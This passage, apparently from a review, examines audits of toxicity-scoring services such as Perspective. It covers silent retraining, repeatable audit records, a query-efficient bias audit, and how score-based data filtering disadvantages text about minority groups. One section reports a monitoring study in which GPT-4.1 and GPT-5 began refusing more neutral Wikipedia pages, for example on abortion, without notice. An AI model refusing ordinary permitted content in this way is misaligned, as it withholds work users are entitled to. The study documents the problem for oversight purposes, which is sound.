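Hartmann and colleagues rank OpenAI and Amazon highest overall, but the order depends on how they measure performance. On ToxiGen, Perspective comes fourth of five by accuracy and second by AUC:

| Service | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 70.4% | 0.792 |
| OpenAI | 70.3% | 0.872 |
| Google Cloud | 62.7% | 0.650 |
| Perspective | 61.6% | 0.829 |
| Microsoft | 59.8% | 0.670 |

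Accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold. Perspective usually scored the hateful texts higher than the harmless ones, but most of the hateful texts fell below the threshold. A site worried about implicit hate could therefore catch more of it by lowering the threshold, and it would have some room to do so because Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts. Lowering the threshold would help much less with Google Cloud or Microsoft, whose scores separated the two kinds of text poorly.

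Hartmann and colleagues examined the five providers' documentation and found that only Jigsaw gave real guidance on setting thresholds. Google Cloud warned customers that they "should not depend on the scores for reliability or accuracy".

Perspective produced the fewest false positives on ToxiGen, although Fasching and Lelkes found that it gave positive sentences higher scores than most other systems did. Both results can be true because its average score for those sentences was 0.1, far below any usual threshold. Its low average on the hateful sentences in their study is consistent with the large share of hateful ToxiGen texts that it missed.

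The choice of texts affects the comparison between Perspective and OpenAI even more. Perspective produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives on Civil Comments, while OpenAI missed fewer hateful texts on ToxiGen. A news site might reasonably have preferred Perspective because its training data resembled the site's comments, but a site with a lot of politely worded racism had more reason to choose OpenAI.

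Most of these figures describe services that have since changed or will soon shut down. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but their documentation lists an OpenAI model from March 2023. Fasching and Lelkes tested its successor, which OpenAI still offered in 2026, but only on constructed sentences. Chance and Chang's audit of November 2026 also includes the successor but covers only texts with three slurs. Microsoft has replaced Content Moderator, so its high error rates from 2024 don't indicate what a new customer would get.

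## Repeating an audit when the model changes

An audit of a hosted service describes the model that was running when the auditor sent the texts. The company can replace that model at any time without changing the interface, and customers may notice only that the scores have changed. Researchers call an unannounced change of this kind silent retraining. The 2024 error rates for commercial services and the older results for Perspective therefore apply to the models in use at the time of testing.

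### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored an old dataset to measure how much Perspective had changed. The dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each cut into a prompt and a continuation. Its creators scored the sentences with Perspective before September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues scored them again in February 2023.

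At a threshold of 0.5, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The paper puts the fall in toxic prompts at 49%, but its own counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. Some of the largest changes were these:

| Prompt | Score in 2020 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club | 0.87 | 0.01 |
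| Arthropods are invertebrate animals that | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Are you developing an IoT product | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| The reason we're such consummate bullshitters is | 0.10 | 0.78 |

All four changes look like corrections. The old version presumably reacted to "Semen", which is Indonesian for cement, and it missed a swear word with an unusual ending.

Perspective's scores probably fell less on ordinary text than these numbers suggest. RealToxicityPrompts sampled 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range. High scores are rare on the web, so filling the top quarter brought in many sentences that the old version had scored high by mistake, such as the one about the football club. Any later version with different mistakes would give those sentences lower scores. In 2023, only 5,228 sentences scored in the top quarter.

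The other attributes also changed, by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the changes with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. It was 0.189 for threat, 0.153 for severe toxicity and 0.097 for toxicity. A researcher who finds one attribute has been stable can't assume the others have been too.

Even small changes in toxicity scores can reorder a ranking of models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, listed toxicity results for 37 language models, but it had scored their outputs at different times since November 2022. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored outputs together. The share of outputs that count as toxic, HELM's main toxicity measure, changed for 13 models, and the rank changed for 24, so at least 11 models moved only because others did. The least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's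 text-curie-001 went from 35th to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models near the bottom had such similar shares that their order meant little even before the rescoring.

Some of the changes were recent. A paper on UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had been accepted only a couple of months earlier. UDDIA's worst output per prompt scored an average of 0.332 in that paper and 0.236 when the same outputs were rescored. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained the difference. Jigsaw ran an online group for such announcements but warned that it could not notify users of every update.

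### Comparing audits from different years

Audits of Perspective from 2018, 2021 and 2024 describe different models, so reading them as a trend is risky. In December 2020, Perspective wrongly flagged 15.9% of HateCheck's neutral mentions of groups. In 2024, the five-service audit found that Perspective had a false positive rate of 1.2% on ToxiGen. These figures are hard to compare because the first comes from identity attack scores on short templates, and the second from the highest of several attribute scores on sentences that a language model wrote. Perspective may have improved, or ToxiGen's harmless sentences may be easier to classify.

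When scores fall overall, fewer harmless texts also score above a fixed threshold such as 0.5, whichever group they mention, so false positive rates fall. But harmless sentences with "gay" could still outrank harmless sentences with "straight" as often as before. Measures based on ranking, such as the average equality gap, therefore better show whether the bias has shrunk, provided that both audits used the same texts. Borkan and colleagues could compare versions 1 and 6 of Perspective this way because they worked at Jigsaw, but outsiders cannot run an old version and need scores saved from when it was in use.

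Some evidence suggests that the changes affected identity terms. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed many prompts with the words "black", "white" and "sex" among those that moved from toxic to non-toxic. They inferred this from a word cloud, which displays common words in large type, and did not check how often the same words appeared in prompts that stayed toxic. Still, this evidence is a reason to be careful with old findings. Dias Oliva and colleagues reported in 2021 that some drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Both kinds of account presumably use some of these words often, so a later version could have ranked them differently.

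Findings that recur across different versions of a model are safer to rely on. In 2020, Perspective flagged every HateCheck case with a reclaimed n-word, and it still gave high scores to texts with that word in the audit that Chance and colleagues published in 2026.

### What a repeatable audit records

To repeat an audit, a researcher needs the exact texts, the date of each query, the model version, the attribute, the threshold and the raw scores. The raw scores matter most because researchers can use them to apply a new threshold or compute a new measure without querying the service again, which they can't do with only a published false positive rate.

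Small differences in how an audit uses the scores also affect its results. Perspective returns a summary score for the whole text and separate scores for parts of it. RealToxicityPrompts used the summary score, whereas HELM used the first of the partial scores, so their results would not be comparable even if the texts were scored on the same day. The RealToxicityPrompts paper calls a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or more, but its code requires a score above 0.5.

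Pozzobon and colleagues also recommend keeping a control set, a fixed group of texts that the researcher rescores whenever a new result comes in. If the control set's scores have changed, all the older results need rescoring. This check takes little effort and reveals a new version even when the company doesn't announce it, but it doesn't show whether the new version is more or less biased.

Perspective users cannot request a particular version or see which one produced a score. OpenAI lets users of its moderation endpoint pin the version from September 2024, and describes such snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version". In an earlier edition of its guide, OpenAI warned that it planned to keep upgrading the underlying model, so rules based on scores "may need recalibration over time". A researcher who requested "latest" instead of the dated version would have to account for these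 upgrades.

A pinned version lasts only as long as the company keeps it running. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current model, built on GPT-4o. OpenAI now marks "text-moderation-007", a fixed version of its older text-only model, as deprecated, meaning that it will eventually be removed. Notice of a removal can be as short as six months. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that it would remove several image models on 1 December. Researchers can avoid this problem by using Detoxify or the downloadable guard models, since they can store their own copies.

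### Monitoring a service for months

Researchers can look for unannounced changes by sending a service the same texts at regular intervals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. It sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. Every two weeks, it prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat the pages, and counts how often they refuse. The system always uses the same revision of each page, so edits to the pages cannot change the results.

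The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages in the summer of 2025, mostly for violence, and its behavior stayed constant between public updates. The paper also lists 92 pages on which the endpoint gave inconsistent verdicts, presumably because the data include results from the older model. To date the older model's behavior, Dai and colleagues had run it on texts for which an earlier audit had saved the outputs. The outputs matched, so they concluded that the model's results could represent its behavior in July 2024. They could make this comparison because the earlier auditors had kept the outputs as well as their error rates.

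The general language models did change without notice. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of the pages on Israel's global image to refusing 60%. Each topic has at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to four pages or fewer. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the pages on abortion to refusing two, or 20%.

Language models can also answer the same request differently each time. After GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose too, Dai and colleagues sent it some of the pages 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. At that rate, one query in four is not refused, so a single query every two weeks can miss a change or suggest one that did not happen. Dai and colleagues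 conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. They may be right, but they had no set of 100 repeats from before the rise for comparison.

Repeating an audit is expensive. One round cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, so weekly rounds of all three for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300. Repeating every query 100 times would raise the yearly cost above a million dollars. The moderation endpoint is free, though, and a toxicity audit can use much shorter texts than encyclopedia articles. AI Watchman uses only neutral pages, so it can detect new over-flagging but not new under-flagging. An audit of bias would also need toxic texts, and enough texts about each group to compare the groups.

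### Auditing with fewer queries

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, propose a method that needs far fewer queries. The auditor starts with a large collection of texts with known labels and wants to estimate the gap between two groups:

gap = AUC for texts about group A − AUC for texts about group B

The method works in rounds:

1. The auditor gets the service's scores for a few texts, with at least one toxic and one harmless text about each group.
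2. A program trains two stand-in models, small language models that should come within 0.01 of every score seen so far. It trains one to make the gap as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible.
3. The two results mark the ends of an interval, and its midpoint is the current estimate of the gap.
4. The program finds the 16 texts on which the stand-ins differ most, gets the service's scores for them, and goes back to step 2.

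Suppose one stand-in gives a comment that the service hasn't scored yet 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. Whatever score the service returns, at least one stand-in must change, and the interval will probably shrink. If they give another comment 0.31 and 0.33, the auditor would learn very little from querying it.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the method on two systems and compared it with stratified sampling, which picks texts at random while keeping each group's share. The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below a target. The middle column covers a version that uses stand-ins but picks texts by stratified sampling.

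| System and target error | New method | Stand-ins with stratified sampling | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier, 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier, 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies, 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini on biographies, 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

In the first row, the stand-ins cut the number of queries by a factor of 13, and choosing the texts cleverly cuts it by a further factor of three.

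That row is also the easiest case. The researchers had biased the classifier, HateBERT, by flipping training labels more often for texts about Black people than for texts about white people, which produced a large gap of about 0.14. The stand-ins were BERT models, close relatives of HateBERT, so they could imitate it well.

GPT-4.1-mini is a commercial model, but its task was to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and the groups were men and women. The true gap was between 0.02 and 0.045, so an auditor who sent no queries and reported a gap of zero would have been within 0.05 of it. The last row of the table therefore means little. The interval contained the true gap in only 33% of rounds, compared with 95% for HateBERT, although it usually missed by only about 0.01. This matters because an auditor of a real service doesn't know the true gap and has to rely on the interval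 to decide when to stop.

Another limitation for audits of over-flagging is that comparing the AUCs within each group can miss a bias that raises all of one group's scores. Hartmann and colleagues expect the method to work for gaps in false positive rates too, but they did not test this.

Nobody has yet shown that the method works on Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint or any other commercial moderation service. Hartmann and colleagues therefore go beyond the evidence when they write in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that such methods make outside audits tractable and that the remaining obstacle is one of governance "rather than a technical one".

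The new method may also save little money. At Amazon's 2024 price, scoring 5,956 comments of 500 characters would cost about $3, while one run of the method takes four to six hours on a powerful graphics processor. The method makes more sense when a service limits the number of queries or when each query goes to an expensive language model. The auditor still needs texts that people have already labeled, and the result applies only to the model version tested.

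### The archive of Perspective scores

Nobody will be able to rerun an audit of Perspective after 31 December 2026. Hartmann and colleagues therefore used it to score the texts in 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026, and published the results. They sent 6,162,826 texts and got scores for 5,897,618. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record includes scores for six attributes and the time of the query, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

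The archive includes many of the texts used in earlier audits. Almost a third of it is Civil Comments, and it also contains HateCheck, HateXplain, the Davidson tweets and Jigsaw's template sentences. A researcher can check, for example, whether Perspective still flagged nearly all of HateCheck's sentences with negated hate in 2026, as it had in 2020. The makers of a new tool can run it on the same texts and compare its errors with Perspective's for each group and at any threshold.

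The archive cannot score new sentences, such as one with a slur that appears in 2027, a HateCheck template filled in with an eighth group, or an AAE tweet rewritten in standard grammar. Its 77 datasets do not include the German tweets and English translations that Nogara and colleagues compared. It also has no scores from earlier versions, so an auditor who wants to know how Perspective scored text in 2018 still depends on what researchers saved at the time.

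The archive also contains identifiers instead of texts, partly because some of the original datasets restrict access. Users have to fetch the texts from the original sources, and some social media posts may no longer be available. Without the text, a score does little to help an auditor judge whether a flag was a mistake.

A researcher could train a model on the archived scores to imitate Perspective. In a side experiment for *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues trained such an imitation of their biased HateBERT classifier. Its scores agreed well with the original's after a few hundred texts, but it needed 500 to 750 to reproduce the gap between the groups. With millions of archived scores, an imitation of Perspective could match the original much more closely than that on familiar kinds of text. But nobody could check its scores on new slang or an unfamiliar dialect, because Perspective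 would no longer be available for comparison.

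## What happens when scores filter and grade language models

A site can change its threshold or stop using a toxicity tool, but a language model keeps what it learned from its training text. Before training a model, developers have scored the text they collected, mostly web pages, and removed whatever scored above a threshold. After training, they have scored text the model wrote. A bias in the scores can therefore affect both what a model learns and how it compares with other models.

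### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that made it standard to grade language models by toxicity scores. A model gets the first half of about 100,000 sentences from the web and writes 25 continuations of each, which Perspective scores. The two measures are the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For harmless prompts, that share was 48% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3, two early OpenAI models.

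These shares are based on the worst of 25 attempts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026), the same GPT-2 model wrote one continuation per prompt, and about 4.2% of its continuations of harmless prompts scored above 0.5.

Gehman and colleagues knew about Perspective's biases but used it because they had at least 80 gigabytes of text to score, far too much for people to label. Three of them checked a sample and agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, so the tool may have been less reliable on model-generated text. The test still spread quickly, and Google used the prompts and Perspective to evaluate its own model in *GLaM* (2021).

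### Filtered models and human ratings

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested the first use. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web pages, and trained others on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective had scored above a threshold. The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

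| Documents kept | Share of C4 | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

These thresholds are very low. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so over 99% of the documents that the strictest filter removed would have passed as harmless at an ordinary threshold.

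Filtering the model's output worked better. The unfiltered model wrote up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. This cut the figure for harmless prompts from 44% to 5%.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. The average human toxicity rating fell along with the average Perspective score, but the raters disagreed with most of the high scores that remained after strong filtering. Of the continuations from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

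When a model writes less toxic text, a larger share of the tool's flags will be wrong, even if the tool is as accurate as before. Once a model rarely writes anything toxic, a further fall in its toxicity score may mostly mean that it mentions gay people less often.

### The cost for minority groups

Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. Welbl and colleagues measured this with the loss, which is lower when a model gives the actual next word a higher probability. The strictest filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47 on documents that Perspective scored below 0.1, and from 2.62 to 3.52 on those it scored at 0.5 or above. Overall, the model trained with this filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size.

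Filtering raised the loss more for text about some groups than others. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for actresses. Of the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Tweets in AAE already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

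A small increase in loss can hide a serious bias, as Welbl and colleagues show for filters on a model's output. If a filter lets through any given text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n.

Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 texts about actresses. The model now produces almost nothing about actresses, but its loss on a 100-token text rises only slightly, by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore not evidence that the model is fair, though a large gap is evidence of bias.

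Human ratings of text generated from AAE prompts differed from Perspective's scores. After the strictest filtering, 22% of AAE prompts and 14% of white-aligned prompts led to at least one continuation with a high Perspective score. Human raters gave the continuations an average toxicity rating of 0.02 for AAE prompts and 0.04 for white-aligned prompts. With 100 continuations per dialect, the raters could have missed a small difference, but they found no sign that AAE prompts led to more toxic text.

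Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic, all based on labeled comments from Civil Comments. One method trains the model further on harmless comments, two change its word choices as it generates text, and one generates ten texts and keeps the least toxic.

With PPLM, a method that changes the model's choice of words, perplexity on harmless tweets rose by a factor of 2.1 for white-aligned English and 4.3 for tweets that mention minority identities. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by 0.74 and 1.46, respectively.

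With GeDi, the other such method, perplexity on AAE rose from about three times the figure for white-aligned English to almost 400 times. This ratio is less informative than it looks, because GeDi can make a model unusable for speakers of any dialect. At its default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used a hundredth of that strength in their main comparison.

Crowd workers also compared the output with the original GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They found the treated models less toxic but usually less fluent and more likely to change the subject. The loss of quality was greater for AAE prompts.

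Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, which is plausible given how classifiers trained on such labels treat AAE, but they did not repeat the test with corrected labels. The methods were also trained on comments from news sites, which probably resemble white-aligned tweets more than AAE tweets. Training GPT-2 further on a random sample of those comments, including toxic ones, would have shown how much of the gap comes from this difference.

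### Less toxic text, worse recognition

A model trained on little abusive text may also be worse at recognising it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents at different Perspective thresholds. The table shows changes relative to a model trained on all the text.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic writing | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
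|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

A threshold of 0.5 removed far more text here than one would expect from Welbl and colleagues' figure of 0.6%. One reason is that this version of C4 had not yet gone through the usual filter, which removes documents containing any word on a list of rude words.

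Most of the 5.2% fall in recognition came from DynaHate, the collection that people wrote to fool classifiers. On SBIC and ToxiGen, the results fell by less than two points. Having less text to learn from probably doesn't explain the losses in question answering, because a separate filter for writing quality kept only 46% of C4 and slightly improved the answers. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

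*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a model trained on filtered text gets worse at recognizing abuse because it sees the words that occur in abuse only in harmless contexts. It therefore has little chance to learn what distinguishes abusive uses from harmless ones.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of clean training text constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total. Models trained with these posts wrote more toxic text but were better at recognising it. The researchers then steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. After strong steering, models trained on a moderate share of 4chan posts were less toxic than the model trained only on clean text.

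*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes an explanation for such results. Filtering may work well for specialist knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons, because a model cannot easily do without it. Insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, so removing examples of insults offers less protection.

### Whose text the filters remove

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) applied 16 automated filters for toxicity, language or quality to web documents in AAE and white-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the AAE documents. The paper's counts imply that C4's word list removed 37% of the AAE documents in the collection, compared with about 8% of all documents.

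However, they identified AAE with a statistical model that was developed on tweets and is used in most dialect audits. Three native speakers found features of AAE in only 23% of the C4 documents that the model had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many documents the model selected were lists of search terms and artists' names. The filters may therefore have removed much junk along with actual AAE. The word list also removed texts that the native speakers considered stereotyping.

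In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of notable people in web pages. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective removed 0.11% to 0.13% of the mentions of each of four groups (men and women of Western and of post-colonial origin). C4's word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Of the seven filters tested, Perspective removed the smallest share of mentions, and its removal rates varied least between groups. But people's names are a poor test of Perspective's known problems with AAE and the word "gay", and a threshold of 0.05 would remove far more than one of 0.8.

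### Circular evaluation

Using the same tool to filter the text and grade the model creates a further problem, which Hartmann and colleagues describe in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. It develops in four steps:

1. Researchers score a collection of text and label everything above a threshold as toxic.
2. They remove the labeled text before training, or use the labels to steer a model away from similar text.
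3. The model learns to avoid whatever the tool scored high, including harmless text. It still learns from toxic text that the tool scored low.
4. The same tool scores the model's output and repeats its earlier mistakes, so it misses the toxic text that remains and cannot detect that harmless text is missing.

Suppose two models each write 100 texts, and the tool flags four in ten harmless mentions of gay people and no politely worded racism:

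| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 5 | 1 |
| Politely worded racism | 5 | 5 |
| Harmless mentions of gay people | 10 | 0 |
| Other harmless texts | 80 | 94 |
| Flagged by the tool | 9 | 1 |
| Toxic according to readers | 10 | 6 |

Filtering removed 89% of the toxic text by the tool's count, but 40% by the readers' count. The model also stopped mentioning gay people after the filtering.

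Welbl and colleagues acknowledged that they filtered the training text with Perspective because it most closely matched what the automatic test measured. When they filtered the model's output, they used a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and grade the output. That classifier was trained on Civil Comments, though, so it may have shared some of Perspective's errors.

Surana and colleagues provide a recent example of a similar loop. They repeated a test of DExperts, a method that steers GPT-2 with two helper models, one trained on harmless comments from Jigsaw's data and the other on toxic ones. At each step, it computes

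log P = log P(GPT-2) + α · [log P(harmless) − log P(toxic)],

where each P is the probability a model gives to a possible next token, and α sets the strength. The result is then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Tokens that the harmless model favors become more likely.

With DExperts, every continuation of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences scored below 0.5 on Perspective. For ToxiGen prompts, 98.5% did, and Surana and colleagues interpret the difference as a weakness of DExperts on implicit hate. That weakness may be larger than the scores suggest, because Perspective missed about three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts in the comparison of commercial services. If it missed the same share here and flagged only hateful texts, the 1.5% it flagged would imply that about 6% of the continuations were hateful.

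The experiments have measured several parts of the loop, including the false positives that remain after filtering and the higher loss on text about minorities. It is an inference that the loop has made today's language models worse for these groups. Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the claim that filtering with Perspective disproportionately removes AAE and LGBTQ content, but Xu and colleagues steered a trained model and did not filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers. The filtered and steered models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and companies now train much larger models and adjust their behavior extensively after training.

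It is also unclear which commercial models were trained on text filtered by Perspective. Stranisci and Hardmeier list DeepMind's Gopher as one, while Longpre and colleagues say its developers used Google's SafeSearch. The recent reports among the 55 technical reports that Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed tend to describe filtering only in general terms. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise mentions "automated filtering" of sexual content and personal data without giving details.

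### Filters that replace Perspective

Newer research filters often use a language model to judge text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores web text for safety with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 language model and a small classifier trained on 10,000 annotated examples. It also rewrites harmful passages to explain the harm, so a model can still learn the facts in them.

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language-model prompt to label three million web pages and trained a classifier, HarmFormer, on a selection of them. HarmFormer separates toxic pages from those that discuss a harmful topic, a distinction a single toxicity score cannot express. Still, most of its false positives were pages reporting on harm, much like the counter-speech that older tools flagged.

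The circularity can remain even when another classifier replaces Perspective. HarmFormer was trained and tested on pages labeled with the same prompt, so repeating the prompt's mistakes raises its test score.

### The case for automatic scores

Human raters in both 2021 studies confirmed that the filtered or steered models wrote less toxic text. A company that released a model without filtering or steering to avoid bias would expose its users to more abuse, some of it aimed at the same minorities.

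Some of Perspective's errors may also matter less in this setting. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity of its own and so should generally not use reclaimed slurs, even where members of the targeted group can. If so, blocking every such slur in a model's output would do less harm than blocking people's posts that contain them. Removing the slurs from training text could still leave the model worse at understanding them.

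A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces about 2.5 million continuations for a single model. Having people rate them all, with three ratings each and ten seconds per rating, would take almost 21,000 hours, much of it spent reading abuse. But a sample can be enough for a check. Welbl and colleagues discovered the false positives by having people rate 300 continuations per model, chosen to include more high-scoring ones. At the same speed, that would take two and a half hours per model.

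## Experiments on the people who label the data

The result of checking a toxicity scoring tool against human ratings depends on who the raters are. Suppose ten annotators, four of them gay, say whether each of three comments is toxic.

| Comment | Gay annotators who say "toxic" | Others who say "toxic" | Majority label | Average | Gay annotators' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite remark that gay people should not teach | 4 of 4 | 0 of 6 | harmless | 0.4 | toxic |
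| Crude joke about the mayor | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | harmless | 0.4 | harmless |
| Friendly use of a reclaimed slur for gay men | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | toxic | 0.6 | harmless |

The majority label for the first comment doesn't show that every gay annotator objected to it. The average records how many people objected but not who they were, so the remark about teachers looks the same as the joke about the mayor. A tool that predicted these averages perfectly would score both at 0.4, and a site with a threshold of 0.7 would leave both up. The gay annotators' label reflects their view of the first and third comments. But it also leaves out six votes on the joke about the mayor for no good reason, since the joke has nothing to do with gay people.

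A split along group lines can also be a coincidence. If four of the ten annotators label a comment toxic for reasons unrelated to their sexuality, they will be the four gay annotators on average once in 210 comments. A dataset of 25,500 such comments would contain about 120 of these accidental splits.

### How much people disagree

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which 17,280 Americans rated the toxicity of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. Each comment got five ratings, and all five were identical for only 15% of the comments. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose the same categories, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time. A random sample would probably show more agreement, because the researchers deliberately included many comments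 with middling Perspective scores, which had caused the most disagreement in a pilot.

They then estimated how a person's traits affect the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", with other traits held constant. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not.)

| Trait | Odds compared with people without it |
|---|---|
| Religion very important | 1.84 times |
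| LGBTQ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | 1.48 times |
| Parent | 1.33 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen others targeted | 0.78 times |

If other people rate 20% of comments as toxic, odds 1.64 times as high mean that LGBTQ people rate about 29% as toxic.

Kumar and colleagues also tested personal thresholds, like those in Jigsaw's Tune plug-in. A single Perspective threshold was right 37% of the time about whether a person would want to see a comment, and personal thresholds were right 68% of the time. They call this an 86% gain in accuracy, but the single threshold was a weak baseline because they had chosen it to maximise F1, which meant flagging most comments. Judging by their figures, a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 57% to 64% of the time. They also seem to have tested each personal threshold on the same comments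 they had used to choose it. Anyone who wanted to hide nothing got a threshold of 1, which guaranteed a nearly perfect result.

Separate thresholds for demographic groups helped much less. The best result, from grouping people by age, was 44%.

### Annotators' beliefs

Conservatives and liberals in that survey were about equally likely to rate a comment as toxic, but they may have objected to different comments. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in AAE without swearing, and five contained swear words. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including some from an established scale of racist beliefs, such as whether minorities "are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights".

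The table gives correlations between beliefs and ratings. A dash means that the study found no significant correlation.

| Belief or trait | Anti-Black posts rated racist | AAE posts rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |

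Based on the squared correlations, annotators' racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation in their ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, but less than 1% for the AAE posts. Annotators' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups' ratings of the AAE posts did not differ significantly.

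A second study used 571 posts and 173 annotators. It planned six ratings for each post, two each from white conservatives, white liberals and Black annotators. This time the AAE posts could contain swear words and slurs, and conservatives rated them as more offensive and more racist. The regression coefficient for racism ratings was 0.21 for all AAE posts and 0.47 for those with the "-a" form of the n-word. Race again had no significant effect, but with only about 35 Black annotators the study could have missed a moderate one.

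The 2019 experiment told workers a tweet's dialect, on the premise that missing information partly explained the labels. These results suggest that some annotators would object to the same words even if they knew the dialect.

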